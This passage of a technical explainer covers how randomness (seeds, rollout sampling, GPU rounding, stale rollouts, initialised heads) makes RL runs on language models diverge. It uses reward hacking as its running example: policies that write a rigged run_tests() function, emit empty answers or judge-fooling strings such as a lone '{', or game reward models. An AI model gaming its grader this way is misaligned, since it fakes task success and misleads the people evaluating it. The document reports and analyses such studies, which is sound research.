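# Components of randomness that make reinforcement learning runs diverge

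## The training loop and the places where chance enters it

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring what it does, and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. For a large language model, acting means writing a response to a prompt. The score, or reward, comes from a grader, which may be a program that checks, for example, whether code passes its tests, or a second language model that scores the response.

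A run is one complete execution of a training job, from the starting model to the last update. Two runs can share their code, data and settings and still end with different models. Often both models do the task about equally well, but sometimes they have learned to do different things. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with a larger language model as the grader, and repeated the job under ten different seeds (a seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator). In half of the runs, the small model began giving wrong responses that the grader accepted, most of them empty. In the other half, such responses stayed rare. On a second set of problems, the split was three runs to seven. Depending on chance, someone who trained the model only once would have concluded either that the grader was sound or that it was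 broken.

Researchers call this reward hacking. To see what could have differed between the runs, it helps to follow a single step of training.

### One step of GRPO

The usual algorithm in reward-hacking experiments on language models is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. The "policy" is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, used a fairly typical set-up to train two small models on programming problems. One step of it goes like this:

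1. The trainer takes the next 16 prompts from a list whose order it fixed beforehand.
2. A separate program, the rollout engine, writes 16 responses to each prompt. Each response is a rollout. The engine builds it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time: the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the engine draws one at random according to those probabilities.
3. The grader gives each of the 256 rollouts a reward: half a point if the code compiles, and three more if it passes the tests.
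4. The trainer compares each rollout with the other rollouts for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage.
5. The trainer changes the model's weights so that the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable, and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less so.
6. The trainer sends the new weights to the rollout engine, and the next step begins.

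Suppose half of the rollouts in a group earn 3.5 points and the other half earn 0.5. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If all sixteen rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt on that step.

Older algorithms estimate the baseline with a value head, an extra output layer that learns to predict the reward. GRPO instead uses the group's average reward. The same response can therefore become more likely in one run and less likely in another, depending on whether the engine happened to sample worse or better responses for the rest of its group.

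### Where the sources sit

Randomness enters the run before the first training step. Deng and colleagues freeze the original weights and train a LoRA adapter, a pair of small added matrices, one of which normally starts with random values. A value head, if there is one, also starts with random values.

Prompt order is the next source of randomness. A shuffle determines which problems the model trains on early, when its behavior is still easy to change, and which problems share a batch.

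Rollout sampling involves far more random draws than any other part of the job. In Deng and colleagues' set-up, each step samples 256 rollouts of up to 1,536 tokens, which can require more than 390,000 draws.

Graders and environments can also add chance. A language model acting as judge may sample its verdict. Test suites have time limits, so a correct but slow program may pass on an idle machine and fail on a busy one. Video games, a standard testbed for older reinforcement learning research, may be random by design. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone, 2018) describes a version of the Atari games that replaces the player's chosen action with the previous one a quarter of the time.

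Arithmetic is a less obvious source of randomness. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum into parts that it adds in parallel. Because it rounds numbers as it goes, the last digits of the total can depend on the order in which the parts are combined. This can happen both when the engine computes token probabilities and when the trainer computes the update.

The last source of randomness is the hand-over in step 6. Expensive hardware sits idle when the engine and the trainer wait for each other, so many training systems let the engine write new rollouts while the trainer is still working on the old ones. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) used a lag of one update, so each batch of rollouts came from weights one version older than the weights it was used to update. A rollout's staleness is the size of this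 gap, counted in versions. In systems with a looser schedule, staleness depends on which machine finishes first.

### What a seed controls, and what it doesn't

The random numbers in a training job mostly come from a pseudo-random generator, a formula whose output looks random but repeats exactly when it starts from the same seed. Initial weights, prompt order and token sampling use these generators, so a seed can fix them. A seed can't fix the order of additions on a GPU or when a machine finishes its work, because these don't come from a generator.

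Nagarajan and colleagues produced five identical training runs of an agent on the Atari game Breakout by controlling every source of randomness. They used a separate generator for each kind of random choice: the idle moves at the start of a game, the exploratory moves, and the selection of past experience to learn from. They also fixed the initial weights and switched on a software setting that makes GPU arithmetic repeatable. To confirm that the runs were identical, they compared the networks' weights at intervals. Fixing seeds alone may not make runs identical. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a reproduction of an earlier reward-hacking experiment, fixes its random seeds but notes that remaining nondeterminism in its software libraries can still make runs differ.

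Language-model experiments rarely separate the generators like this. Researchers usually set one number, "the seed", which feeds several sources of randomness at once. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), the seeds 0, 1 and 2 fix the data order in a preliminary fine-tuning stage, the sampling during GRPO and the sampling during evaluation. The researchers also planted 14 judge-fooling strings in the fine-tuning data, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:", at three different doses, and the seed determines which strings get which dose. Comparing seed 1 with seed 2 in that study therefore partly compares two deliberate treatments. Deng and colleagues give prompt order its own seed, which is part of the training recipe and is shared by all ten repeats of that recipe, so prompt order can't be the reason those repeats start hacking at different times.

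A seed is therefore a label for a set of random draws, and "the seed caused the hack" means only that something in that set did, or something outside it that nobody was controlling. A seed number also doesn't tend to produce the same behavior in different programs. If a programmer adds one line that draws an extra random number, every later draw from that generator shifts, and seed 1 produces a different run.

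### Random differences and constant distortions

Some problems in a training job aren't random. Deng and colleagues configured a memory-saving version of their optimizer, the routine that turns gradients into weight changes, but it was incompatible with another part of the software, which automatically swapped in the standard version. The swap happened in every run, so it may have shifted all of the results, but it can't explain why one run started hacking before its twin.

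A grader's flaws usually distort every run in the same way rather than creating differences between runs. One of the judges that Lyu and colleagues tested accepts a lone "{" as a correct answer on 63% of problems, whichever run it is grading. A policy can be rewarded for "{" only because of this flaw, but whether it writes "{" often enough to learn the habit still depends partly on chance.

Whether a factor counts as randomness depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. Nagarajan and colleagues ran the same repeatable program on two machines with different GPUs, operating systems and library versions. Each machine reproduced its own learning curve exactly, but the two curves differed. If a cluster sends each job to whatever machine is free, the same hardware difference varies from run to run. Similarly, a staleness of exactly one update distorts every run alike, but a lag that depends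 on network traffic varies between runs. Training-inference mismatch, the gap between the token probabilities that the rollout engine and the trainer compute from the same weights, can have both a constant part and a varying part.

A factor held constant across runs, such as the model, can easily matter more than chance. In one experiment, Golechha and colleagues first fine-tuned four models on synthetic documents that described the available hacks, then trained each model twice with different seeds. Both Olmo models learned to hack in both runs, and neither GPT-OSS model did in either run. Two runs per model is thin evidence, because a model that hacks in 30% of runs would show no hacking in two attempts about half the time. Still, the two runs agreed for every model, which suggests that the model, not the seed, decided the outcome here.

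### Exploit, propensity and onset

An exploit is a behaviour that earns reward through a flaw in the reward or the grader without doing the intended task. In the main environment of Deng and colleagues, each prompt includes a notice that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, but the prompt never shows that function. Nothing stops the model from writing its own run_tests(), and if it does, the grader runs the model's version. A solution earns the three points for passing either the real tests or this check. So a broken program that comes with a test function approving everything collects the full 3.5, exactly as much as a correct one. (The study's "hack" label is a little wider than the definition here. It also covers correct solutions that arrive with a rigged test function.)

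Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used a cruder flaw in which code that exits before any test has run counts as a pass. They also made the test cases incorrect, so that honest solutions fail and there is little competition for the exploit.

Propensity is the probability that the current policy produces a given exploit in one rollout, and it changes with every update. Researchers estimate it by sampling. For example, Deng and colleagues drew 1,024 responses per prompt before training began. An exploit's exposure is the expected number of times it is rewarded per step, which equals its propensity multiplied by the number of rollouts per step and the grader's acceptance rate.

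Onset is the training step at which the exploit's frequency passes a stated threshold, and studies choose very different thresholds. Deng and colleagues use the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. Lyu and colleagues test the policy every ten steps and use the first of two consecutive tests at which the rate is at least five percentage points above its starting value. Their definition places onset when the exploit is starting to spread rather than when it dominates, so onset steps from the two studies shouldn't be compared.

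### Whether, when and which

Chance may affect whether a run finds an exploit, when it finds one, and which one it finds if several are available. These effects are easy to confuse.

Whether researchers see an exploit depends partly on how long they watch the run. Lyu and colleagues stopped at step 300, so a run that would have started hacking at step 310 counts as one that never did. Deng and colleagues assign runs that never cross the threshold an onset equal to the last step, so these runs look the same as runs that crossed it at that step. A source of randomness that only delays an exploit can therefore seem to have prevented it.

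Averages can also hide variation between runs. Jose and Stastny trained four or five runs per condition because they expected runs to vary, but their curves of hacking over time average only the runs that learned to hack. The curves therefore show when hacking takes off, but not how often it does. The final checkpoints don't show the timing, because by then the hacking runs have reached a hacking rate of nearly 100%. At that point whole groups earn the same reward, so the advantages fall to almost zero and the policy stops changing.

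The exploit that takes hold first in a run can differ from the one that remains at the end. In several of Lyu and colleagues' runs, one string took hold, and a second string that the judge accepted more often later replaced it.

The sources, in the order in which they enter the loop:

| Source | Where it enters | When it first acts | Does a seed fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly initialised weights (LoRA adapter, value head) | Set-up, before the first step | Usually at the first update, since a standard adapter starts with no effect on the output | Yes |
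| Prompt order | Choice of prompts | First batch | Yes |
| Rollout sampling | Token draws in the rollout engine | First token of the first rollout | The draws, yes; the probabilities behind them, only if the arithmetic repeats |
| Random environment or grader | The task itself, or grading | First observation or first grade | Its own random draws, yes; time limits, no |
| GPU arithmetic | Rollout engine and weight update | First computation | No; it takes repeatable GPU routines |
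| Stale rollouts | Hand-over of new weights to the engine | First update on rollouts from older weights | No, where timing sets the lag |

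## How a tiny difference grows into a different run

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training data. Two policies that differ slightly will eventually generate different rollouts. Those rollouts get different rewards, the updates push the policies further apart, and the next rollouts differ more. In supervised training, the examples exist before the run starts, so two image classifiers that have drifted slightly apart still train on the same photographs in the same order.

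Nagarajan and colleagues call this the cascading effect. In GRPO, a single token can start it. In the earlier group of sixteen rollouts, eight passed with an advantage of +1 and eight failed with an advantage of −1. Suppose that in a second, otherwise identical run, the engine samples a different token in the middle of one of the passing programs. Every later token depends on that one, so the rest of the program changes, and the program now fails. The group's mean reward drops from 2 to about 1.81, and the advantages become about +1.13 for the seven passes and −0.88 for the nine failures. All sixteen rollouts now contribute to the weight update with a different strength, although fifteen of them contain the same text in both runs.

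After that update, the two policies give slightly different probabilities to nearly every token. If both runs use the same random numbers, most draws will still pick the same token, because a tiny change in the probabilities only affects a draw when the random number falls right at the boundary between two tokens. But a step can involve 390,000 draws. If each had a one-in-100,000 chance of picking a different token, about four would, and each of those would change the rest of its rollout.

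### The Breakout experiment

Nagarajan and colleagues measured this on their Breakout agent, whose runs they could make bit-for-bit identical. The agent used deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates how much future score each possible move will bring. At first all of the agent's moves are random, and the random share falls to 10% over the first million frames. For the rest of its moves, the agent chooses the one with the highest estimate. It stores its last million steps of play and trains on small random batches of them.

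The researchers trained six groups of five agents for 20 million time steps each. They controlled every source of randomness in one group and let only one source vary in each of the others. Every 250,000 steps, they scored the agents on 100 games without any random moves. For all but one group, each game began from its own fixed starting position, so any difference in score had to come from a difference between the networks.

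The table shows the spread within each group. Relative standard deviation is the standard deviation of the five scores divided by their mean. "Final" means the network at the end of training, and "best" means the highest-scoring network from any point in each run.

| Source released | Mean final score | Standard deviation, final | Relative, final | Relative, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 146.7 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
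| Minibatch sampling | 132.8 | 8.9 | 6.7% | 21.5% |
| GPU arithmetic | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Exploration (random moves) | 126.9 | 21.4 | 16.9% | 11.4% |
| Environment | 29.0 | 10.9 | 37.7% | 26.0% |
| Initialisation | 108.6 | 47.4 | 43.6% | 23.6% |

With exact arithmetic, the five runs in the GPU row would have been identical. They started from the same weights and made the same exploratory moves, and they had the same experience for tens of thousands of steps, until rounding differences grew large enough to change a move. By the end, the standard deviation of their scores was 12.4% of the mean. In every group with a released source, the spread was small at first and grew during training.

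Five runs are too few to rank the sources in the table. If scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation estimated from five runs has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. That interval is 9 to 45 points for GPU arithmetic and 28 to 136 for initialisation. Nagarajan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between initialisation and exploration, but they did find one between initialisation and GPU arithmetic at a lenient threshold of 0.1.

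The ranking also depends on the measure. Minibatch sampling has the smallest spread in final scores, but when the researchers compared best networks, it had the largest standard deviation in points because one of the five runs briefly scored over 200. The environment ranks high because its spread is divided by a low mean; in points, its spread is smaller than that of GPU arithmetic. The environment runs also used a harder version of the game, with randomly repeated actions, and were evaluated differently. The experiment does show that any one of these sources, including rounding, is enough to make runs end with visibly different scores.

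### The same sensitivity without the feedback loop

Supervised training is also very sensitive to small differences, so the feedback loop isn't the whole explanation. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten categories. They did 100 runs for each source of randomness, varying only that source: the initial weights, the data order, the random cropping and flipping of the images, or the GPU library's arithmetic. Whichever source they varied, the standard deviation of accuracy was between 0.22 and 0.25 percentage points, and two runs classified about 10.6% of the test images differently. Varying all the sources at once gave 0.26 points and 10.7%.

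They then looked for the smallest change that would have the same effect. They changed one weight in the first layer by a single bit, the smallest possible step for a 32-bit number, which in their example was about 5 parts in 10 billion. The altered network's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.18 points after one pass through the training data, 2.33 points after two, and 10.42 points after three. By the end of training the gap had shrunk to about 0.1 points, but the two networks were still different. Over 100 such runs, pairs of networks disagreed on 10.6% of the images, practically as many as when the researchers redrew every weight at random.

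The sources of randomness looked so alike because any change to the weights, however slight, sets off the same amplification. This amplification occurs only in networks with at least one hidden layer. When Summers and Dinneen made the one-bit change to a linear model, none of its test predictions changed.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, repeated the experiment with a different network and found that the result depends on how long training lasts. Jordan multiplied one random weight by 1.001 at the start. After 128 passes through the data, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for two networks with entirely different seeds. In short training jobs, changing the single weight produced 7.0–7.5% disagreement, while a full reseed produced about 8.5%. The same pattern held when Jordan varied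 one whole source of randomness at a time. After a single pass, any one source gave 25–40% less variation than all three together. After 64 passes, with 4,000 runs per condition, varying only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, and varying everything gave 0.160.

So a tiny difference needs time to grow to full size. Reinforcement learning runs on language models are often short (Lyu and colleagues stopped theirs at step 300), and in a short run a large early difference may still affect the outcome more than a small one. The feedback loop probably makes differences grow faster than in image classification, but we can't tell how much faster from these supervised experiments.

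### Why single-source effects don't add up

If each source alone produces nearly the full spread, there is no simple way to say how much of the variation each one causes. For example, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained language models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. Their training was bitwise repeatable, so runs could differ only through the initial weights and the data order. The standard deviation of the final loss (the model's prediction error) was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied.

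If the two sources were independent and their effects simply added up, their variances would add too. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the combined standard deviation would be

√(0.0076² + 0.0072²) ≈ 0.0105,

which is well above the measured 0.0082. In terms of shares, the initial weights alone produced 86% of the total variance and the data order alone produced 77%, which makes 163%.

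Kim and colleagues trained only five models per condition, so these estimates are as rough as the Breakout ones and can't rule out simple addition on their own. The larger experiments can rule it out. If the effects of the four sources simply added, the standard deviation in Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers would be about 0.47 points, but Summers and Dinneen measured 0.26 with 100 runs per condition.

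As a toy example, suppose a run's outcome is the last digit of A + B, where A and B are random whole numbers. If B is fixed and A varies, the last digit takes every value from 0 to 9, and the same happens if A is fixed and B varies. Either source of randomness alone therefore produces as much variation as both together. Whether a particular value of A is lucky depends entirely on B.

Statisticians handle this by splitting the total variance into three parts:

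V = V_A + V_B + V_AB

V_A is the part of the variance that A explains on average across the values of B. V_B is the same for B, and V_AB is the interaction, the part that depends on the particular combination of A and B. An experiment that fixes B and varies A measures V_A + V_AB, at least when averaged over the possible fixed values of B. The reverse experiment measures V_B + V_AB, so adding the two results counts the interaction twice. In the figures from Kim and colleagues, the two results add up to more than 100% of the variance, and the excess is the interaction. It accounts for about 63% of the variance, the initial weights for 23% and the data order for 14%. With so few runs this only illustrates the method, but it shows why fixing one source may reduce the variation so little. Holding the initial weights fixed left the interaction in place and removed only about 12% of the standard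 deviation.

Ignoring this can lead to the wrong conclusion. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, Morin and Willetts (2020) trained an image classifier 50 times with the same seed, so that only GPU arithmetic varied, and 50 times with different seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy in the same-seed runs was 74% of that in the different-seed runs, and for loss it was 87%. They concluded that GPU arithmetic dominates the other sources. But standard deviations don't sum to 100%. As a share of variance, 74% becomes 55%, which would leave 45% for the seeds even if the effects did add up. Morin and Willetts also had no runs with different seeds and repeatable arithmetic. Going by the results of Summers and Dinneen, such runs would probably have shown nearly the full spread too, and the same reasoning would then have made the seeds look dominant.

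### When two runs part ways

How much a small change affects a run also depends on when it happens. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network up to some step, made two copies, and finished training each with a different data order and different random alterations of the images. They then blended the two sets of weights in varying proportions and measured the error of each blend. If the error stays flat across the blends, the two networks have settled in the same valley of the loss, but if it rises in between, they are in different valleys separated by a barrier.

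When the copies separated at the start of training, blends of all but the smallest network did no better than random guessing. The barrier disappeared when the copies shared the first 3% of training for a small network on CIFAR-10, or the first 20% for a larger network on ImageNet, a much bigger image collection.

Frankle and colleagues gave the copies different randomness for the remainder of training, whereas Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, nudged one copy once and kept everything afterwards identical. Changing one weight at the start of training was enough to send the copies to different valleys, but the same nudge had much less effect only 0.5% of the way through. Small differences grow exponentially in a textbook chaotic system, but here neither the distance between the weights nor the height of the barrier grew exponentially.

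Reinforcement learning on a language model starts from a pre-trained network, and Kwok and colleagues found such networks to be orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones. That is some reason to expect less divergence than in the Breakout agent, which started from random weights. But more pre-training didn't always improve stability. On some tasks, the longest-trained version of BERT, an older language model, was the least stable under fine-tuning, and longer pre-training also made the OLMo model less stable when it was fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. These experiments all used supervised fine-tuning on fixed data, so differences between the networks couldn't change the data they were trained on.

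These results seem to conflict with another experiment by Summers and Dinneen. They kept their runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data, let them differ randomly after that, and still got nearly the full spread in accuracy. By the standard of Frankle and colleagues, a network of that kind should have settled into a valley long before then. The results probably seem to conflict because a valley has room for many different networks. Two networks without a barrier between them can still classify individual images differently, so whether two runs have diverged depends on the test. For reward hacking, the relevant test is whether one run exploits the grader and the other doesn't, and neither the height of a barrier nor the distance between weights measures that. In the fine-tuned language models of Kwok and colleagues, those two measures barely correlated with each other.

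### Whether the spread is avoidable

Small differences between reinforcement learning runs do not always lead to widely different final scores. In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) studied whether wide variation between runs can be avoided, using simulated robots that learn to move from camera images. They picked the five tasks with the highest relative variance and trained 40 agents on each. On a walking task, the mean score was 769 with a standard deviation of 350. Most of that spread came from a few agents that got stuck early and never learned to walk, while the rest had similar scores.

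Bjorck and colleagues tested whether an unlucky start explained why some runs did badly. For each task, they took ten combinations of initial weights and initial experience and trained two agents from each, with all later randomness independent. The scores of agents with the same start were almost uncorrelated, so the start had little effect on how well an agent did.

This is compatible with Nagarajan and colleagues' finding that the initialisation group had the largest relative spread, because the two experiments measure different things. In the last-digit example, two runs that share A but not B have unrelated outcomes, yet changing A alone can change the outcome completely. The correlation between paired runs reflects only V_A, the effect that a start has regardless of what follows. Varying initialisation while holding everything else fixed measures V_A + V_AB. A set of initial weights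 can therefore change how a run ends without making the result better or worse on average. This is another reason not to expect a seed that led to hacking in one job to do so in a slightly different one.

The real cause was the network's design. Its last step squeezes each action into the range from −1 to 1. When the numbers going into that step are very large, the output sticks at one end of the range and the training signal nearly vanishes. All of the agents seemed to start in this state, and most got out of it. Bjorck and colleagues rescaled the numbers in the layer before the output to a fixed overall size, added a small penalty for extreme actions, and gave the image-processing part of the network some extra training at the start. On the walking task, the standard deviation over 40 runs fell from 350 to about 6, and the mean rose from 769 to 964. With further changes aimed at tasks where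 reward is rare, the average standard deviation over 21 tasks fell more than threefold.

The repaired agents still had different seeds and still learned from their own experience, so the cascading effect was presumably as strong as before. Without the trap, however, it no longer made some of them fail. Of the five tasks that varied most after the main repair, four had sparse rewards, where the agent earns nothing until it succeeds. An exploit that the policy rarely produces also gives a sparse reward, so this remaining variation is probably a better guide to reward hacking than the variation the repair removed.

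### Different weights, same behaviour

Recent results from language models suggest that runs can diverge and still end with similar overall scores. *MLToolBench* (2026) describes an agent built on a 35-billion-parameter model that learns to do machine-learning development tasks. Three runs from the same checkpoint, with different task orders and rollout sampling, ended with success rates of 69.2%, 68.0% and 68.8%. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports similarly small differences for programming problems. Over three seeds, the share of problems solved at the first attempt had a standard deviation of about half a point or less for a 32-billion-parameter model, and 0.7 to 1 point for a 7-billion-parameter one. The rates of different kinds of failure varied somewhat more. In one condition with the larger model, 17.3% of programs hit limits on resources such as running time, with a standard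 deviation of 1.3 points.

*LODESTAR* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one component of a question-answering system and ran one job twice with the same seed. The two runs differed only in rollout sampling, the order of additions and the assignment of grading work to machines. Their average scores differed by 0.0010, while three runs on differently seeded training data had a standard deviation of 0.0054. A single pair is only weak evidence that the training data matters much more than execution, because two runs would land that close together about one time in ten even if execution alone had produced a standard deviation of 0.0054.

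Training runs with similar scores can still produce models that behave differently. Jordan trained 60,000 copies of an image classifier and found that they were almost equally accurate overall but got different images wrong. Their accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of about 0.15 points, but Jordan estimated that it would be only 0.033 on an unlimited supply of such images. The differences were larger in two cases. Fine-tuning a large version of BERT was unstable, and the real differences between runs were about 2 points. Classifiers trained on ordinary photographs also varied more on images unlike their training data, by 0.257 points on sketches compared with 0.034 on more photographs.

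Reward hacks and correct programs earn the same reward in Deng and colleagues' main environment, so two runs could have the same reward curve even if only one of them hacks. A stable average score is therefore weak evidence that every run behaves the same way.

Runs can also separate at once and still all learn the same exploit. Both of Golechha and colleagues' Olmo runs learned to hack, although their different seeds would have given them different rollouts almost from the beginning. If the starting policy already produces an exploit often enough, every run will sample it and be rewarded for it, even if the exact tokens differ. A source of randomness can determine whether a run finds an exploit only if it separates the runs while the exploit is still rare enough for one run to find it and another to miss it.

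## Randomly initialised weights: value heads, reward-model heads and LoRA adapters

Every reinforcement learning run on a pretrained language model starts from the same weights. If GRPO updates those weights directly, it adds no new ones, so there is no random initialisation to differ between runs. New weights appear only when the job adds a component. PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, adds a value head. A learned grader needs a head that turns a language model's internal state into a score, and adapter training adds LoRA matrices. These additions are a small share of the weights, whereas the Breakout agent's entire network started out random.

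### Value heads

The value head in PPO (proximal policy optimization) is usually a single layer. It uses the model's internal state at each token to predict the finished rollout's reward. In the simplest version, the advantage is the actual reward minus this prediction.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and the policy is right half the time. An accurate head predicts 0.5, which gives advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. A badly initialised head might predict −3, which gives advantages of +4 and +3, so the update reinforces a wrong answer almost as strongly as a correct one. Averaged over many rollouts, this offset does no harm, because probabilities must add up to one and so the policy can't make every response more likely. In a single batch, though, the update favours whichever responses the engine happened to sample.

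PPO usually also replaces part of the reward with the head's predictions at later tokens. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical setting, in which the weight on the final reward shrinks by 5% for every token between the one being credited and the end. A token 100 places before the end would get only about 0.6% of its credit from the reward itself (0.95^100). The rest would come from predictions, and here the errors don't average out. If a random head happens to predict high rewards after a certain phrase, the policy learns to write that phrase, whatever score the grader gives it, until the head improves.

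*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends starting the head at or near zero, because large initial values lead to huge advantages and unstable updates. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes OpenAI's 2019 code for learning from human feedback, which initialises the value head to exactly zero. The head then starts every run by predicting zero for every input, which removes this source of randomness. It can still learn, because the gradient for its weights depends on the model's internal state, which isn't zero.

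The scale of the initial weights may matter less than this advice suggests. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on simulated robot control. The scale of the last layer's initial weights mattered much less for the value network than for the policy network, where smaller weights alone raised performance on one task by 66%. In a language model, the policy's last layer comes from pre-training, so only the value network's last layer, the less sensitive of the two, is new. But these agents had separate policy and value networks, and the experiment compared scales of initial weights, not different random draws at the same scale.

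Many developers avoid a fresh value head by copying the value network from the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces this standard practice to OpenAI's InstructGPT, and Huang and colleagues follow it too. However, *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) found that this initialisation makes the advantages of early tokens too high, which pushes the policy towards shorter answers. Every run that starts this way has the same bias.

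To fix this, the paper trains the value model on rollouts from a frozen policy until its predictions are good, and only then updates the policy. *S3AC* (2026) also pre-trains its value model, and found that the new head dominates the gradients early in this stage. By the time policy updates begin, most of the effect of the head's random initialisation has probably disappeared.

A value head's initial weights could therefore affect whether a run finds an exploit if they are random and sizeable and the policy trains from the first step. They can't if they start at zero, and they probably matter little after value pre-training. This is an inference from how PPO works, since none of these experiments varied only the head's random draw and counted exploits.

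### Reward-model heads

A reward model is a language model whose last layer gives a single score instead of token probabilities. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses that people have ranked. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where r is the score, x the prompt, y⁺ the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so the loss shrinks as the preferred response pulls ahead. The scoring layer starts from random weights.

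The reward model is trained before reinforcement learning begins, so its random initialisation can't make two runs differ if both load the same finished model. If each run trains its own reward model, the reward functions differ slightly, and the ways to exploit them may differ too.

Older experiments with text classifiers, which have the same structure, give some idea of how much a random head can matter. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT on four classification tasks. The only new weights were the 2,048 in the last layer, 0.0006% of the model. They combined 25 initialisations with 25 data orders on three tasks, and 15 with 15 on the fourth, for 2,100 runs in all. On a task about whether one sentence implies another, the standard deviation of accuracy across all runs was 6.9 points. Holding either the initialisation or the data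 order fixed reduced it only to 6.6 or 6.7.

Much of that spread came from runs that failed to learn anything. Some initialisations also seemed better than others whatever the data order, and one ranked first on two tasks, second on another and third on the last. Dodge and colleagues tested the best initialisation against the worst, which makes significance too easy to find, because the extremes of 25 random draws will always look different. On one dataset, however, the p-value was 0.000002, which is hard to explain by that selection alone. So some initial weights for a head can work better than others, whereas Bjorck and colleagues found almost no such effect in their simulated robots.

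McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on a similar task, varying the head's initial weights and the data order together. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. But on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Some models relied on shared words while others used some grammar, and both strategies worked about equally well on the ordinary test. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that found the two kinds of model in separate valleys of the loss surface.

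Reward models can have the same problem, because the human rankings cover ordinary responses, while reinforcement learning moves the policy towards unusual ones. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?*. They pre-trained T5, an older language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy into a reward model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size. Within each set, the standard deviation of validation accuracy was at most 1.2 points.

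Despite this, on the summarisation and chat tasks, two reward models with different pre-training seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Reward models with the same pre-training seed agreed more often. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy against one of the summarisation reward models, the disagreement grew during training.

Some of the resulting exploits depended on the reward model, while others appeared with all five. On the chat task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human rankings, but policies trained with three of the five reward models wrote lists roughly half the time. With all five, training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed numbers from them, and training for general summary quality made them much longer. The greater length plausibly comes from the data, since the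 preferred summaries in the human rankings were already slightly longer than the rejected ones.

Averaging several reward models helped somewhat. When a single large reward model was used to select the best of several summaries, the selected summaries beat the untrained policy's 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pre-training seeds raised it to 90%. But averaging didn't remove the biases the models shared, and the policy trained on the averaged chat score also wrote lists about half the time.

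The fine-tuning seed, which would set a new head's initial weights, therefore matters less than the pre-training seed. This is somewhat reassuring, because developers who retrain a reward model normally start from the same pretrained model. But the fine-tuning seed could still have a large effect on a particular exploit. The five reward models in the list comparison differed in their pre-training, so the experiment can't show how often a new head alone would have changed the outcome.

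Huang and colleagues ran their whole summarisation pipeline, from supervised fine-tuning through the reward model to PPO, with four seeds. The accuracy of their smallest reward models, with one billion parameters, had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. Yet two of the PPO runs at that size drifted far from the starting policy and began to write summaries with all the words run together. These two runs had higher reward than the others, but GPT-3.5, used as an outside judge, preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Because the seed changed every stage at once, the difference could have come from the reward model, the starting policy or PPO itself.

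If runs train their own reward models, initialisation could plausibly affect which exploits exist as well as which ones the policy finds. Eisenstein and colleagues' results support this for reward models as a whole, but attributing it to the head's random weights is an inference. Initialisation can't affect which exploits exist when the grader is a program or a fixed judge, as in the experiments of Deng and colleagues and of Lyu and colleagues.

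### The first update of a LoRA adapter

A LoRA adapter adds the product of its two small matrices to a frozen weight matrix W₀:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ has m rows and n columns, B is m × r and A is r × n. The rank r is usually between 4 and 64, and α is a fixed scaling factor. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 16, the adapter has about 131,000 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

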